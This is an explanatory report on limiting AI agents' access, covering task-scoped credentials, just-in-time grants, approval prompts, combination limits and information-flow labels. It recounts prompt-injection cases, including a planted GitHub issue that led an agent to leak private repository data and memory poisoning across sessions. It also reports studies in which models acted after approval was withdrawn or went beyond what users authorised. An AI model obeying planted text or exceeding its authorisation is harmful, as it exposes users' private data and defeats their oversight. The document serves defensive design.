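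PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, covers those details. Each service receives the user's signed request and runs a language model to translate it into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the exact call the service should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to that card of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to the card but asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to anybody else.

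The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, a public test of agent security. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption and 29 required the user's approval. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. They also tested PAuth on 634 calls that changed a recipient or amount, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition, and it blocked all of them.

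| | MiniScope | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The agent's plan and the tool documentation | The user's request |
| Limits | Which groups of operations the agent may use | Each call, including its recipient and amount |
| Depends on | A user who notices an excessive request | An unambiguous request and a correct translation |
| Changes required | Software between the agent and the services | Software at each service, or a trusted intermediary |

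PAuth gives the agent much less authority than MiniScope does, but it spreads information more widely, because a service has to read the task to check a call against it. The prototype sends the full request to every connected service, so a bank connected to the clinic-booking assistant would learn about the skin clinic even though it has no part in the booking. The paper accepts that services must see the request if the agent isn't trusted. A version that sent the request only to the services involved would leak less.

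### Invented, poisoned and vague tasks

Language models wrote the tasks for both Noyan's study and MiniScope. Noyan had people review a sample of 60 labels and reports almost perfect agreement, calculated after disagreements were settled. The review supports the labels but provides little evidence about whether employees would phrase their requests as the models did. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have partly memorised what each department usually does. Noyan proposes leaving one department out of training to test this.

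All 600 task descriptions were also honest. Noyan expects the classifier to "faithfully over-grant" if an attacker can influence the description. Suppose a company's agent handles support tickets, and the text of each ticket becomes its task. A customer could write that resolving the complaint requires access to the customer database and external email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of attack, prompt injection, as untrusted text that borrows the user's authority. If the classifier accepts the customer's claim, only the role ceiling and the forbidden pairs still limit the agent's access, and the ceiling alone closed just 27.9% of the exposure.

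One defence is to fix the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents by predicting an upper limit on the permissions a task needs before the project's files or any tool results are available. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that one model write the whole plan first and a second component carry it out, with access only to the tool each step requires. A hostile web page then can't add a step, though it can still corrupt the text a planned step sends. Neither method helps with the support ticket, because the task itself is written by an outsider.

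Setting permissions early also requires a clear request. *Beyond OAuth* treats ambiguity as separate from authorisation and assumes that the user or the agent has already resolved it. But one of its original tasks is to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version gives her name, her email address and two channels. Somebody had to read Bob's message to write this version. If the agent does that, it needs access to the messages before anyone can tell what else the task requires. By the time they can tell, the agent has read text the user didn't write.

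## Granting access only when it is needed, and withdrawing it

If nobody can tell at the start what a task will require, software can grant access step by step. Under *just-in-time access*, a system issues permission when a step requires it and withdraws it soon afterwards. The usual alternative is *standing access*, which an agent keeps whether or not its current task uses it.

An assistant that books four appointments a month, and spends ten minutes on each, needs the health record for at most 40 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. If the assistant has standing access, a thief who steals its credential can use it at any time. A time limit reduces that risk but does little against a planted instruction, because the assistant reads the instruction during the task, while its access is open. To stop such an attack, the system also has to check what each request is for.

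### One grant from start to finish

Surapani and colleagues describe the general procedure, and Silverlock gives many of the details in *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare. Suppose the clinic-booking assistant needs the referral number.

1. The program that runs the agent proves its identity to an issuing service.
2. The model proposes a call, which is to read the referral number from this user's health record. The program freezes the whole request, including the record, the field and the recipient, so that nothing can alter it after the check.
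3. A policy check compares the request with the user's rights, the task and the values in the call. The user must have the right to read the record, the task must require it, and the field must be the referral number.
4. If the request passes, the issuing service creates a credential for that one field, valid for perhaps two minutes. The credential works only with a secret key that the program holds and the model never sees, so a stolen copy is useless by itself.
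5. The program makes exactly the call that passed the check. The record system verifies the credential and returns the number, which enters the context.
6. The credential expires. If the agent needs the record again, it has to make a new request.

Freezing the request closes a gap in current standards. One of them, DPoP, ties a credential to a key, but its proof covers only the address and type of a web request, not the payment amount. Without a frozen copy, the program could pass the check with a $20 payment to the clinic and then send $2,000.

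The policy check also needs rules. Software can predict them from the task text, with the errors that Noyan measured, but Silverlock would have a person write a template for each kind of task. The issuing service then grants only the access that the template, the user's own rights and the resource owner's policy all allow. Refusing access at this stage is very effective because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out, no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that the system never issued.

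Choosing the right expiry time is hard. Surapani and colleagues write that a credential may stay valid after the task has ended, or expire halfway through and interrupt the work. A system can add other limits, such as a maximum number of uses. According to *Beyond OAuth*, PAuth's permissions end once the task's exact calls have run.

### A first identity that is not a master key

The agent needs an initial credential to request any others. If that first credential opened everything, anyone who stole it could skip the rest of the procedure. Surapani and colleagues avoid this by separating identity from authority. The first credential establishes only which program is making the request, and the issuing service separately grants the power to act.

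Microsoft recommends the same division in its July 2026 guidance. Each agent keeps one permanent identity with a named human owner, so the company using the agent can track it and shut it down. Extra rights last only until the workflow ends, when the agent returns to a minimal role.

Silverlock's main example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers. When a scheduler starts the job, the issuing service exchanges the program's broad identity for a credential that lasts ten minutes. The credential lets the program read the report and the two ledgers, send support requests to the processor, and post a short summary to the finance team's channel. The model never receives the key or any general ability to send messages.

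Even when access is granted only as needed, an attacker who steals the agent's identity credential or takes over the program surrounding the agent can request anything the issuing service would grant. The service therefore has to get the task from the user or the scheduler, not from the agent, which may be following a planted instruction.

### The GitHub token and the attack on it

By contrast, the coding assistant described by Parkinson and colleagues always has access to about 40 tools when it uses the older type of GitHub token, although it needs only two to summarise one repository's issues. If the user can reach 50 repositories and every tool works in each, the token allows 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs only two of them, or 0.1%.

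The user could create a newer, "fine-grained" token that can only read that repository. But the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Someone who has to make a new token for every task will be tempted to make one that covers them all.

GitHub (2026) describes how its connector for agents handles three kinds of login.

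| Login | Tools the agent sees | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token | Only those the token's permissions cover | The connector hides the rest |
| Fine-grained token | All of them | GitHub refuses calls outside the token's permissions |
| OAuth | Not specified | The connector asks for more permission when a call requires it |

Hiding tools shortens the list the agent sees but doesn't change what the token permits. OAuth logins come closest to just-in-time access, since the connector requests permission only when the agent needs it. To withdraw access promptly, Parkinson and colleagues point to another GitHub feature that gives registered applications tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour.

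They also sketch how an agent could fix the failing build under temporary access. It reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, requests write access, publishes the fix six minutes later and gives up both permissions. If it had requested both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have held write access more than three times as long. (The timings illustrate the idea and do not come from an experiment.)

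Parkinson and colleagues cite an attack on this arrangement, which Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes. Using a demonstration account, researchers planted instructions in an issue on its public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent copied details from private repositories into the public one, including the invented user's salary and plans to move abroad. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls this a proof of concept and says it did not exploit a bug in GitHub's connector.

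A one-hour token for all the repositories would have allowed the same leak as the permanent one, because the agent took only moments to read and publish the data. A policy check based on the task would have stopped the attack when the agent asked for a private repository, since summarising public issues doesn't require one.

GitHub (2025) later announced that the connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, but this scan might not catch a salary or a plan to move. GitHub's separate system for automated agent workflows offers more protection by narrowing default access. An agent can read the current repository and public ones, but needs extra authentication to read other private repositories.

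### Should an agent have any standing access?

Recent proposals disagree about whether to abolish standing access or only reduce it. Silverlock would give an agent no access beyond its current task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would let agents with a good enough reputation keep permanent permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to undo. In high-stakes fields such as health care, an agent would get access only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. If it handed part of the task to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions for that part. Microsoft's guidance falls between the two proposals, giving an agent a small permanent role with temporary additions.

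Standing access saves time on routine work, but judging each permission separately is risky. Microsoft warns that an agent's connections to email, files, support tickets and code may each look low-risk, yet the agent may combine them in ways nobody approved. A good reputation, like a good record in testing, is also weak protection against prompt injection. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling an agent's credentials if its reputation suddenly falls, but the agent may already have done the damage by then.

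Silverlock's approach depends on templates that grant neither too much nor too little access, and it would use activity logs to find both kinds of mistake. A permission that many successful runs never used could be removed, and one whose refusal repeatedly coincides with failed work might be added. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. Approved changes apply only to later tasks.

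None of the three documents measures how well its design works. Silverlock gives a worked example, Microsoft offers advice, and Tomašev and colleagues present a conceptual framework.

### Checking approval at the moment an action takes effect

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested working software on a narrower problem, in which an agent reads an approval, spends several minutes preparing an action and then carries it out after the owner has changed their mind.

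The paper collects 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the product did. In one case, the product still accepted a user's approval to run a script after the script's contents had changed. But in 12 of the 17, nothing changed between the approval and the action. In some of these, the product ran commands with arguments that the approval screen had not shown.

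In the main experiment, five models carried out 18 tasks that involved changing something on a test service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. With two such events per task, each model had 36 runs in each experimental condition. The table shows how often the model completed the task without valid authorisation.

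| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.)

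The first column overstates how badly the models did, because their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even in those 14 cases, the four models with complete data each went ahead without authorisation between 8 and 13 times. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because that model checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models checked in fewer than half.

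Even a careful agent can miss a withdrawal that comes just after its last check. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the final check in the service that makes the change. The service checks that this exact change is currently approved and makes it in the same indivisible operation, so no withdrawal can come between the two steps.

In a coding experiment, the owner withdrew permission to publish after GPT, Fable and Sonnet had read the approval, without telling them. When the publishing service did not check for approval, the models published in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests every time. When the service did check, they published nothing to the live site. In 11 of those 12 runs, they published to a staging site instead. The release instructions named that site as a fallback, and the models had separate approval to use it.

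The software was bound to stop every unauthorised change, because it enforced the same rule that the experiment used for scoring. The timing result is more informative. The software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same rule.

Very short credential lifetimes can block legitimate work. When the approval and the record belonged to separate services, the approval service issued a single-use credential. In a test with 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no changes finished before a 100-millisecond credential expired, but nearly 99% finished within one second. On cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. A designer setting a credential's lifetime therefore has to allow for delays in the agent's own software as well as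 for risk.

### Who approves the access?

A policy check may leave some decisions to a person, and people quickly get used to saying yes. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, which does not give the number of users or prompts. The post also introduces a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the figure.

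In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will also approve 97%.

An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful in a test environment than with their own files, which could explain the low overall rate but less easily explains the decline over a session.

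| Approval | What a person decides | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | Whether one action may run | Up to hundreds of times a day | People stop reading |
| Per task | Whether a plan and its access are acceptable | Once per task | The agent may need something the plan left out |
| By policy | What every task of one kind may do | Once per kind of task | One mistake affects every run |

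When an agent has to ask for approval before each call, users tend to go back to giving it standing access. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Invariant Labs observed the same habit with the application in its GitHub demonstration, which asks before each tool call by default, though many users choose to allow every call.

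People seem to pay more attention when reviewing whole tasks than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented and 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they disliked the proposed solution rather than the access it required, so the gap does not measure attention to security alone.

Approval by policy takes most decisions away from the user. Silverlock would ask people to approve new templates and a few high-risk actions within them. Anthropic's automated check instead uses a model to judge each action against general rules and the user's messages. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls, so neither can lead it to a bad decision.

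In the March tests, this check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history. Software that replaces the human reviewer must still work out what a short request permits.

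Surapani and colleagues propose matching the method of granting access to the risk. An agent could make low-risk reads with a narrow credential, the service would check riskier operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This seems the best use of people's limited attention, if they can see what they are approving. The approval prompt should show the exact action and the sources that influenced it, and offer a narrower alternative. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from the issuing service's records, because a planted instruction may control the explanation the agent gives.

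### What withdrawal cannot take back

Withdrawing a credential stops the agent from using it again, but doesn't reverse what the agent has done or remove what it has read. After the clinic-booking assistant loses access to the health record, it could still type a diagnosis it read there into the booking form, even though an administrator would correctly see that its access had ended.

Withdrawing access may not stop further use immediately. Parkinson and colleagues note that a withdrawal takes time to spread, that systems may keep cached tokens, and that requests already under way will finish. In Santos-Grueiro's design for separate services, the single-use credential stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the original approval. A longer lifetime makes interruptions less likely but extends the time the credential remains usable after withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro also states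 that the design's guarantee does not cover information an agent has already disclosed.

A company can sometimes repair the effects of an agent's action. Microsoft advises companies to practise this in advance, along with disabling an agent and replacing its credentials. Staff can close a batch of tickets that an agent opened by mistake, but they can't undo a disclosure once someone has read the email. A time limit on access offers little protection against irreversible actions like this, since a disclosure takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would either forbid such actions or require approval each time.

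Once an agent has read a file, withdrawing access does not remove the information from its context, so reading is the step that matters most for need-to-know. Systems that classify actions by whether they can be undone usually treat reading as safe. Anthropic's auto mode, for instance, lets Claude read files without consulting the automated check, because reading changes nothing. This is sensible for preventing damage to files, but it does not address need-to-know.

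Removing information an agent has already read requires ending the session and clearing any saved copies. Parkinson and colleagues would start a new session only at the owner's request, so that an agent can't clear its own history whenever a rule blocks it. But ending the session also discards whatever the agent still needs for the task, and if the new session has to read the same record, the agent will hold that information again. While the session continues, the remaining option is to restrict what the agent may do next based on what it has already read.

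## Limits that depend on what the agent has already read

Software that checks each request separately cannot stop an agent from gathering a dangerous combination. If an agent asked for the packing list for container 4471 and, an hour later, for the yard schedule, the software would approve both because neither is useful to a thief alone. Together they would lead a thief to unguarded missile parts.

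Checking each request more carefully would not help, because software that ignores the agent's history has to give the same answer about the schedule whether or not the agent has read the packing list. It can allow access to both documents or permanently block one, but it can't let an agent read whichever one it needs and then refuse the other. That requires a *combination limit*, a rule that forbids certain kinds of access together in one session, and a record of what the agent has already accessed in that session. The record has to be kept after permission to read a document ends, because the document's contents are still in the agent's context.

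Noyan's forbidden pairs had no such record, since they applied to the permissions an agent held, whether or not it had used them.

### The consultant and the two oil companies

At a financial firm, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its rival, although the firm may not mind which of the two the analyst works for. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this existing practice into a rule that a computer can enforce.

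The computer sorts files by the company they concern, and sorts the companies into groups of competitors. It also keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, which records who has opened what. When a user requests a file, the software works through these steps:

1. If the user has already opened a file about the same company, allow the request.
2. Otherwise, if the user has opened a file about a competitor of that company, refuse it.
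3. Otherwise, allow it.
4. After allowing a request, mark the file as opened in the table.

A new user has an empty row and can start anywhere. The sequence below extends Brewer and Nash's own example by one bank.

| Request | Companies already opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A's drilling plan | None | Allow |
| Bank A's loan book | Oil Company A | Allow |
| Oil Company B's drilling plan | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refuse |
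| Oil Company A's accounts | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allow |
| Bank B's loan book | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refuse |

If the user had started with Oil Company B, the software would have refused Oil Company A instead. According to Brewer and Nash, Bell and LaPadula's labels can't reproduce this because the labels fix in advance what a person may open and don't record what the person has opened. If an analyst falls ill, for example, whether a colleague can safely take over the analyst's client depends on which files the colleague has already read.

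Information can also get around the wall through a shared file. One analyst may have access to the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies a figure from Oil Company A's file into the bank's, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's file only if they can't read undisguised information about any other company.

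Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that this second rule lets a user get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. An agent under this rule could read two clients' files but could not then save anything about either. Kessler proposes adding new walls as information moves between files.

### Whose history counts

Brewer and Nash prove that a firm covering five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. It may need more, because if all five have also read Oil Company A's files, none of them is allowed to read Oil Company B's. This is barely a problem for agents, because it is easy to start a new session with an empty history.

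That convenience also lets users get around the limit. Brewer and Nash insist that the history belongs to the person, not to the person together with a program, because otherwise anyone could read both oil companies' files by opening them in two programs. A user with two agent sessions can do the same and then read both answers.

How long the system must keep a record of what has been read depends on the harm the designer wants to prevent. If the user may see both files, and the worry is that an agent with both in its context will send them out together, by mistake or because it has been hijacked, a separate record for each session is enough. If the user is not entitled to the combination, as with the Army's 168 sets of readiness ratings, the record has to follow the user from session to session. Such a record only grows, because the software can't detect what a person has forgotten. It also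 omits anything the user learned outside the system, such as from a colleague.

### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

In the container example, the two documents together reveal a fact. Some combinations are dangerous although nobody infers anything from them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns one of these. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

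- it processes input that an attacker could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can communicate with outsiders or change something

A stranger's email can contain an instruction to steal a health record, and an agent that follows it can send the record out through a booking form. This risk exists even though the email, record and form reveal no new secret when combined. Removing the agent's access to any one of the three prevents this leak. Meta applies this rule to an assistant that manages a user's inbox.

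| What the assistant gives up | How it might still work |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

The second version is safe but useless to someone who needs to answer mail. The third version is the most practical for the clinic-booking assistant, which has all three properties. The assistant could fill in the form at the clinic's known address and show it to the user before sending it. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a fresh session, Meta would require human approval or another reliable check.

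The rule counts kinds of access, not amounts, so an agent that reads one private file and an agent that reads 10,000 each count as having the same one property. The expense-report assistant that revealed its user's job search could also satisfy the rule, because nobody had planted an instruction. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

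Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. An agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate, and only then open internal systems. This is sound if the channel is really closed and the agent has not already set up something, such as a mail-forwarding rule, that would carry the data out later.

### Putting a price on access

A ban works for combinations that somebody can name, but less well for gradual accumulation, where no particular file is one too many. In 2004 the JASON advisory group proposed a budget for this instead. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year. That number has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. Agencies should then share more and more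 information until they reach the limit. The aim was to maximise the flow of information within a tolerable risk, whereas the existing system tried to minimise the risk.

JASON measured the risk of access in tokens. Parkinson and colleagues quote its definition of one token as the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would use more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) reported the group's view that showing a cleared person a document once on a secure terminal is inherently less risky than handing over a paper copy. An analyst with few tokens left would therefore have a reason to read on screen.

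The proposal left open how to share out the tokens. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, suggested an internal market in which employees bid for them. In their simulations, the market produced more benefit for a given risk than either allocation by managers or Bell and LaPadula's rules. The simulated employees acted rationally, and the model assumed an organisation can estimate risks and benefits reasonably well.

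Critics of priced access doubt that anyone can estimate the prices. Molloy and colleagues answer that every access rule rests on a guess about risk, and that a fixed supply of tokens sets a numerical limit even if the guesses are wrong. The supply does limit how many tokens are spent, but if the prices are ten times too low, the real harm can be ten times the intended limit. Employees may also hoard tokens, or run out and be unable to do urgent work.

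A budget handles the kind of accumulation in the *Taylor* case. If each of the Army's 168 units uses one token and a reader has 50, the reader can't assemble the full set. But a budget doesn't help with the container, because the packing list and the schedule together use two tokens, the same as any two harmless documents. Adding up tokens repeats the mistake in Quist's arithmetic unless the number of tokens an item uses depends on what the reader already has.

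### A price that rises near a forbidden combination

In Parkinson and colleagues' design, *elastic least privilege*, an agent starts each task with a small baseline of access that doesn't draw on its budget. It can lease more, up to a limit its owner has set, but each minute of extra access uses up some of the budget, which refills over time. Some combinations of properties are forbidden regardless of how much budget remains, and the main example is Meta's three properties together.

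The properties are "sticky", meaning that a session keeps the properties of everything it has had access to, even after that access ends. If an agent reads a private file and then gives up the permission, the session still counts as having handled private data. The design is stricter than Meta's rule because outside communication is sticky too. An agent that has browsed the web and then lost its connection still couldn't open private files.

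The price of all leased access rises as the session approaches a forbidden set. If *φ* is the share of that set the session already has, the multiplier is

*1 / (1 − φ)*

| Properties held, out of three | *φ* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Refused |

The formula would divide by zero at the third property, but the software checks for forbidden sets before it calculates a price, so the division never happens.

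The basic rates are 1 unit a minute for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A coding agent's baseline might include reading the issues on a public repository. Strangers can write those issues, so the session starts with one property, which multiplies the rates by 1.5, and reading the repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second property, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together then use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The rate for the same read permission has doubled, from 1.5 units a minute to 3. An agent that can see these rates has a reason to postpone the write permission until it needs it.

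In a second example, the agent reads a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It requests one private repository a minute. Repeated requests use extra units, so the agent's total use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and it doesn't have enough units for the ninth. The software immediately refuses the agent's request to write to the public repository, because that would complete the forbidden set. It refuses again half an hour later, after all access to the private repositories has ended. The owner receives one alert, which lists 22 private repositories the agent requested when it should have been summarizing public issues.

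The ban prevented the leak in this example, and the budget contributed much less than it seems to. Parkinson and colleagues charge the budget for the time an agent holds access, but an agent can copy a repository in seconds. With their example figures, an agent could read all 48 of the user's private repositories, holding each for ten seconds, and use about 170 of its 600 units. The budget limits how long a hijacked agent can control resources, but does little to limit how much it learns.

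Nobody has evaluated elastic least privilege. Its figures come from a short illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues say that agents may ignore the prices or save budget by leaving work undone. A hijacked agent could also use the prices to learn which files are sensitive, and could spend the whole budget to stop legitimate work. The sticky properties also block some legitimate tasks, such as moving private code into a public repository for a developer. That task needs all three properties, which is the forbidden combination, so starting a new session wouldn't help. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the code and hand it to a separate session.

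### Memory, sub-agents and shared files

A limit on each session fails if information can pass from one session to the next. Suppose that on Monday an agent with no access to private data reads a hostile web page and saves a planted instruction to its long-term memory as a "user preference". On Tuesday, a new session loads the memory, opens the health record and sends a form to the clinic. Tuesday's log lists private data and outside communication but no untrusted input, so the session appears to satisfy the Rule of Two, even though the saved instruction is untrusted input and all three properties are present.

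Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks of this kind, in which someone plants text through an ordinary interaction, without direct access to the memory. Memory can also carry secrets between sessions, as when an agent saves a diagnosis in one session and repeats it in another. A saved note therefore has to keep the properties of the session in which it was written. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that yet meets the obligation to remove or revoke what an agent has already written to memory. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the operator discards the session's memory along with its context.

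An agent can also hand work to other agents. If each sub-agent started with an empty record, an agent that had read private data could ask a new sub-agent to post the data publicly. Parkinson and colleagues prevent this by making sub-agents share their parent's properties and budget.

That works only inside one system. Kochar and colleagues trace a trip booking in which the user's agent passes the job to a travel company's agent. The travel company's agent books through a separate system and sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. Three parties now have the details, but the user typically knows only about the agent they first spoke to. That agent's records can't limit what other information the hotel combines with the dates.

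### Labels that follow the data

Marking the data is more precise than marking the whole session. Under *information-flow control*, every item carries a label, anything made from several items gets a label derived from all of theirs, and software checks the label before the data goes anywhere. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep secrets from people who may not see them, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy text from influencing important actions. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that addresses both leaks from combining information and leaks across sessions.

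*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a label with two parts: a list of people who may read it and a level of trust. When items are combined, only people on every list may read the result, and it takes the lowest trust level among the items.

| Item | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | User, clinic, family doctor | Trusted |
| The clinic's last letter | User, clinic | Suspicious |
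| The health record | User, family doctor | Trusted |
| The context after reading all three | User | Suspicious |

The assistant can no longer send anything to the clinic, not even the referral number. Reading more can't fix this, because each new item can only shorten the list of permitted readers.

The timing of the check also matters. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Software that checks only the current label finds nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. Before allowing the call, the software has to work out what the label would be afterward and check that label.

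These labels, like Bell and LaPadula's, miss the mosaic effect. Labels that name their sources would let software detect that a message drew on both the packing list and the yard schedule, but someone would still have to write a rule against sending the two together.

### How much the labels restrict

Labels that only ever get stricter will restrict more and more of an agent's work, a problem known as *label creep*. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose one agent makes *m* tool calls in a single context, and *b* of them, at random positions, return sensitive data. Every call from the first sensitive one onwards counts as restricted, which on average makes

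*(m + 1) × b / (b + 1)*

restricted calls. With 20 calls in all, the numbers are:

| Sensitive calls | Restricted calls, on average | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 53% |
| 4 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 10 | 19.1 | 95% |

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They spread tasks of up to 20 calls over several agents, each with its own label, and varied the connections between them. An agent that passes on a sensitive message takes on the message's label, so indirect routes spread the restriction. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Connecting the agents in a ring raised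 it by about three points over the same baseline.

Using more agents reduced creep but added connections to monitor. Connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. Even with ideal connections, a good deal of the work remained restricted, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement can prevent this without a way to remove labels. The simulation didn't use a language model. It counted calls made under a restrictive label, and a real policy would refuse only some of those.

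One way to remove unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) did this for an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B. It removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. This trades security for usefulness. If misses are independent, an agent that runs 50 similar tasks has about an 86% chance of at least one.

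*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead uses a second model to compare each proposed output with the protected records, releasing it only if the two are unrelated, and reports very low leakage. This check would let the booking assistant send a message about lunch after reading the health record, but would presumably block the referral number, which comes straight from that record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. Someone would then have to set a limit on how much an output may reveal.

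### Keeping the pieces in different contexts

The surest way to stop an agent from combining two pieces of information is never to put them in the same context. Christodorescu and colleagues consider wiping the context and working out permissions again whenever the user gives a new instruction. They call this secure but note that it makes the agent less useful, because it loses what it had learned.

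Splitting a task among several agents avoids some of that loss. In a pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed, one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The second model can't act on a planted instruction, but it also can't look anything up. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the reading agent keep its tools and uses labels to limit what it may do with them after it has read something untrusted.

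Kravchenko and colleagues create the second context only when a task needs one. The main agent starts a temporary branch, which opens the restricted document, returns an answer in a fixed format and ends. The main agent's label doesn't change. For the clinic, a branch could read the health record and return only a referral number. The number keeps its restrictive label, so the call that sends it to the clinic would still need approval, but the assistant could go on using its other tools freely.

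The fixed format limits how much information a branch can return. A branch that may answer only "yes" or "no" can't return a diagnosis in words, but its answer can still be false if the document it read contained a planted instruction. A long free-text field would let the branch return nearly anything.

In tests on simulated office work and a public set of attacks, agents with this protection completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were a fair sample of attacks, attacks would probably succeed less than about 0.2% of the time. Real attackers choose their methods after studying the defence, so this estimate is little help in predicting how often they would succeed. The lower end of the completion range, where more than a third of tasks failed, is a better guide to how many failures a company might have to accept.

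## What agents do with too much access and with too little

The limits described so far come from outside the agent, but it still makes choices within them. It has to pick between permitted tools that would both do a job, and when it lacks a fact or a permission, it has to notice and decide whether to ask, guess or stop.

### Choosing a powerful tool when a weaker one would do

Suppose a manager asks an agent to change whom an employee reports to. One tool makes the change through the ordinary personnel system, which checks it and keeps a log. Another writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks. Both tools would work, so least privilege requires the agent to use the first.

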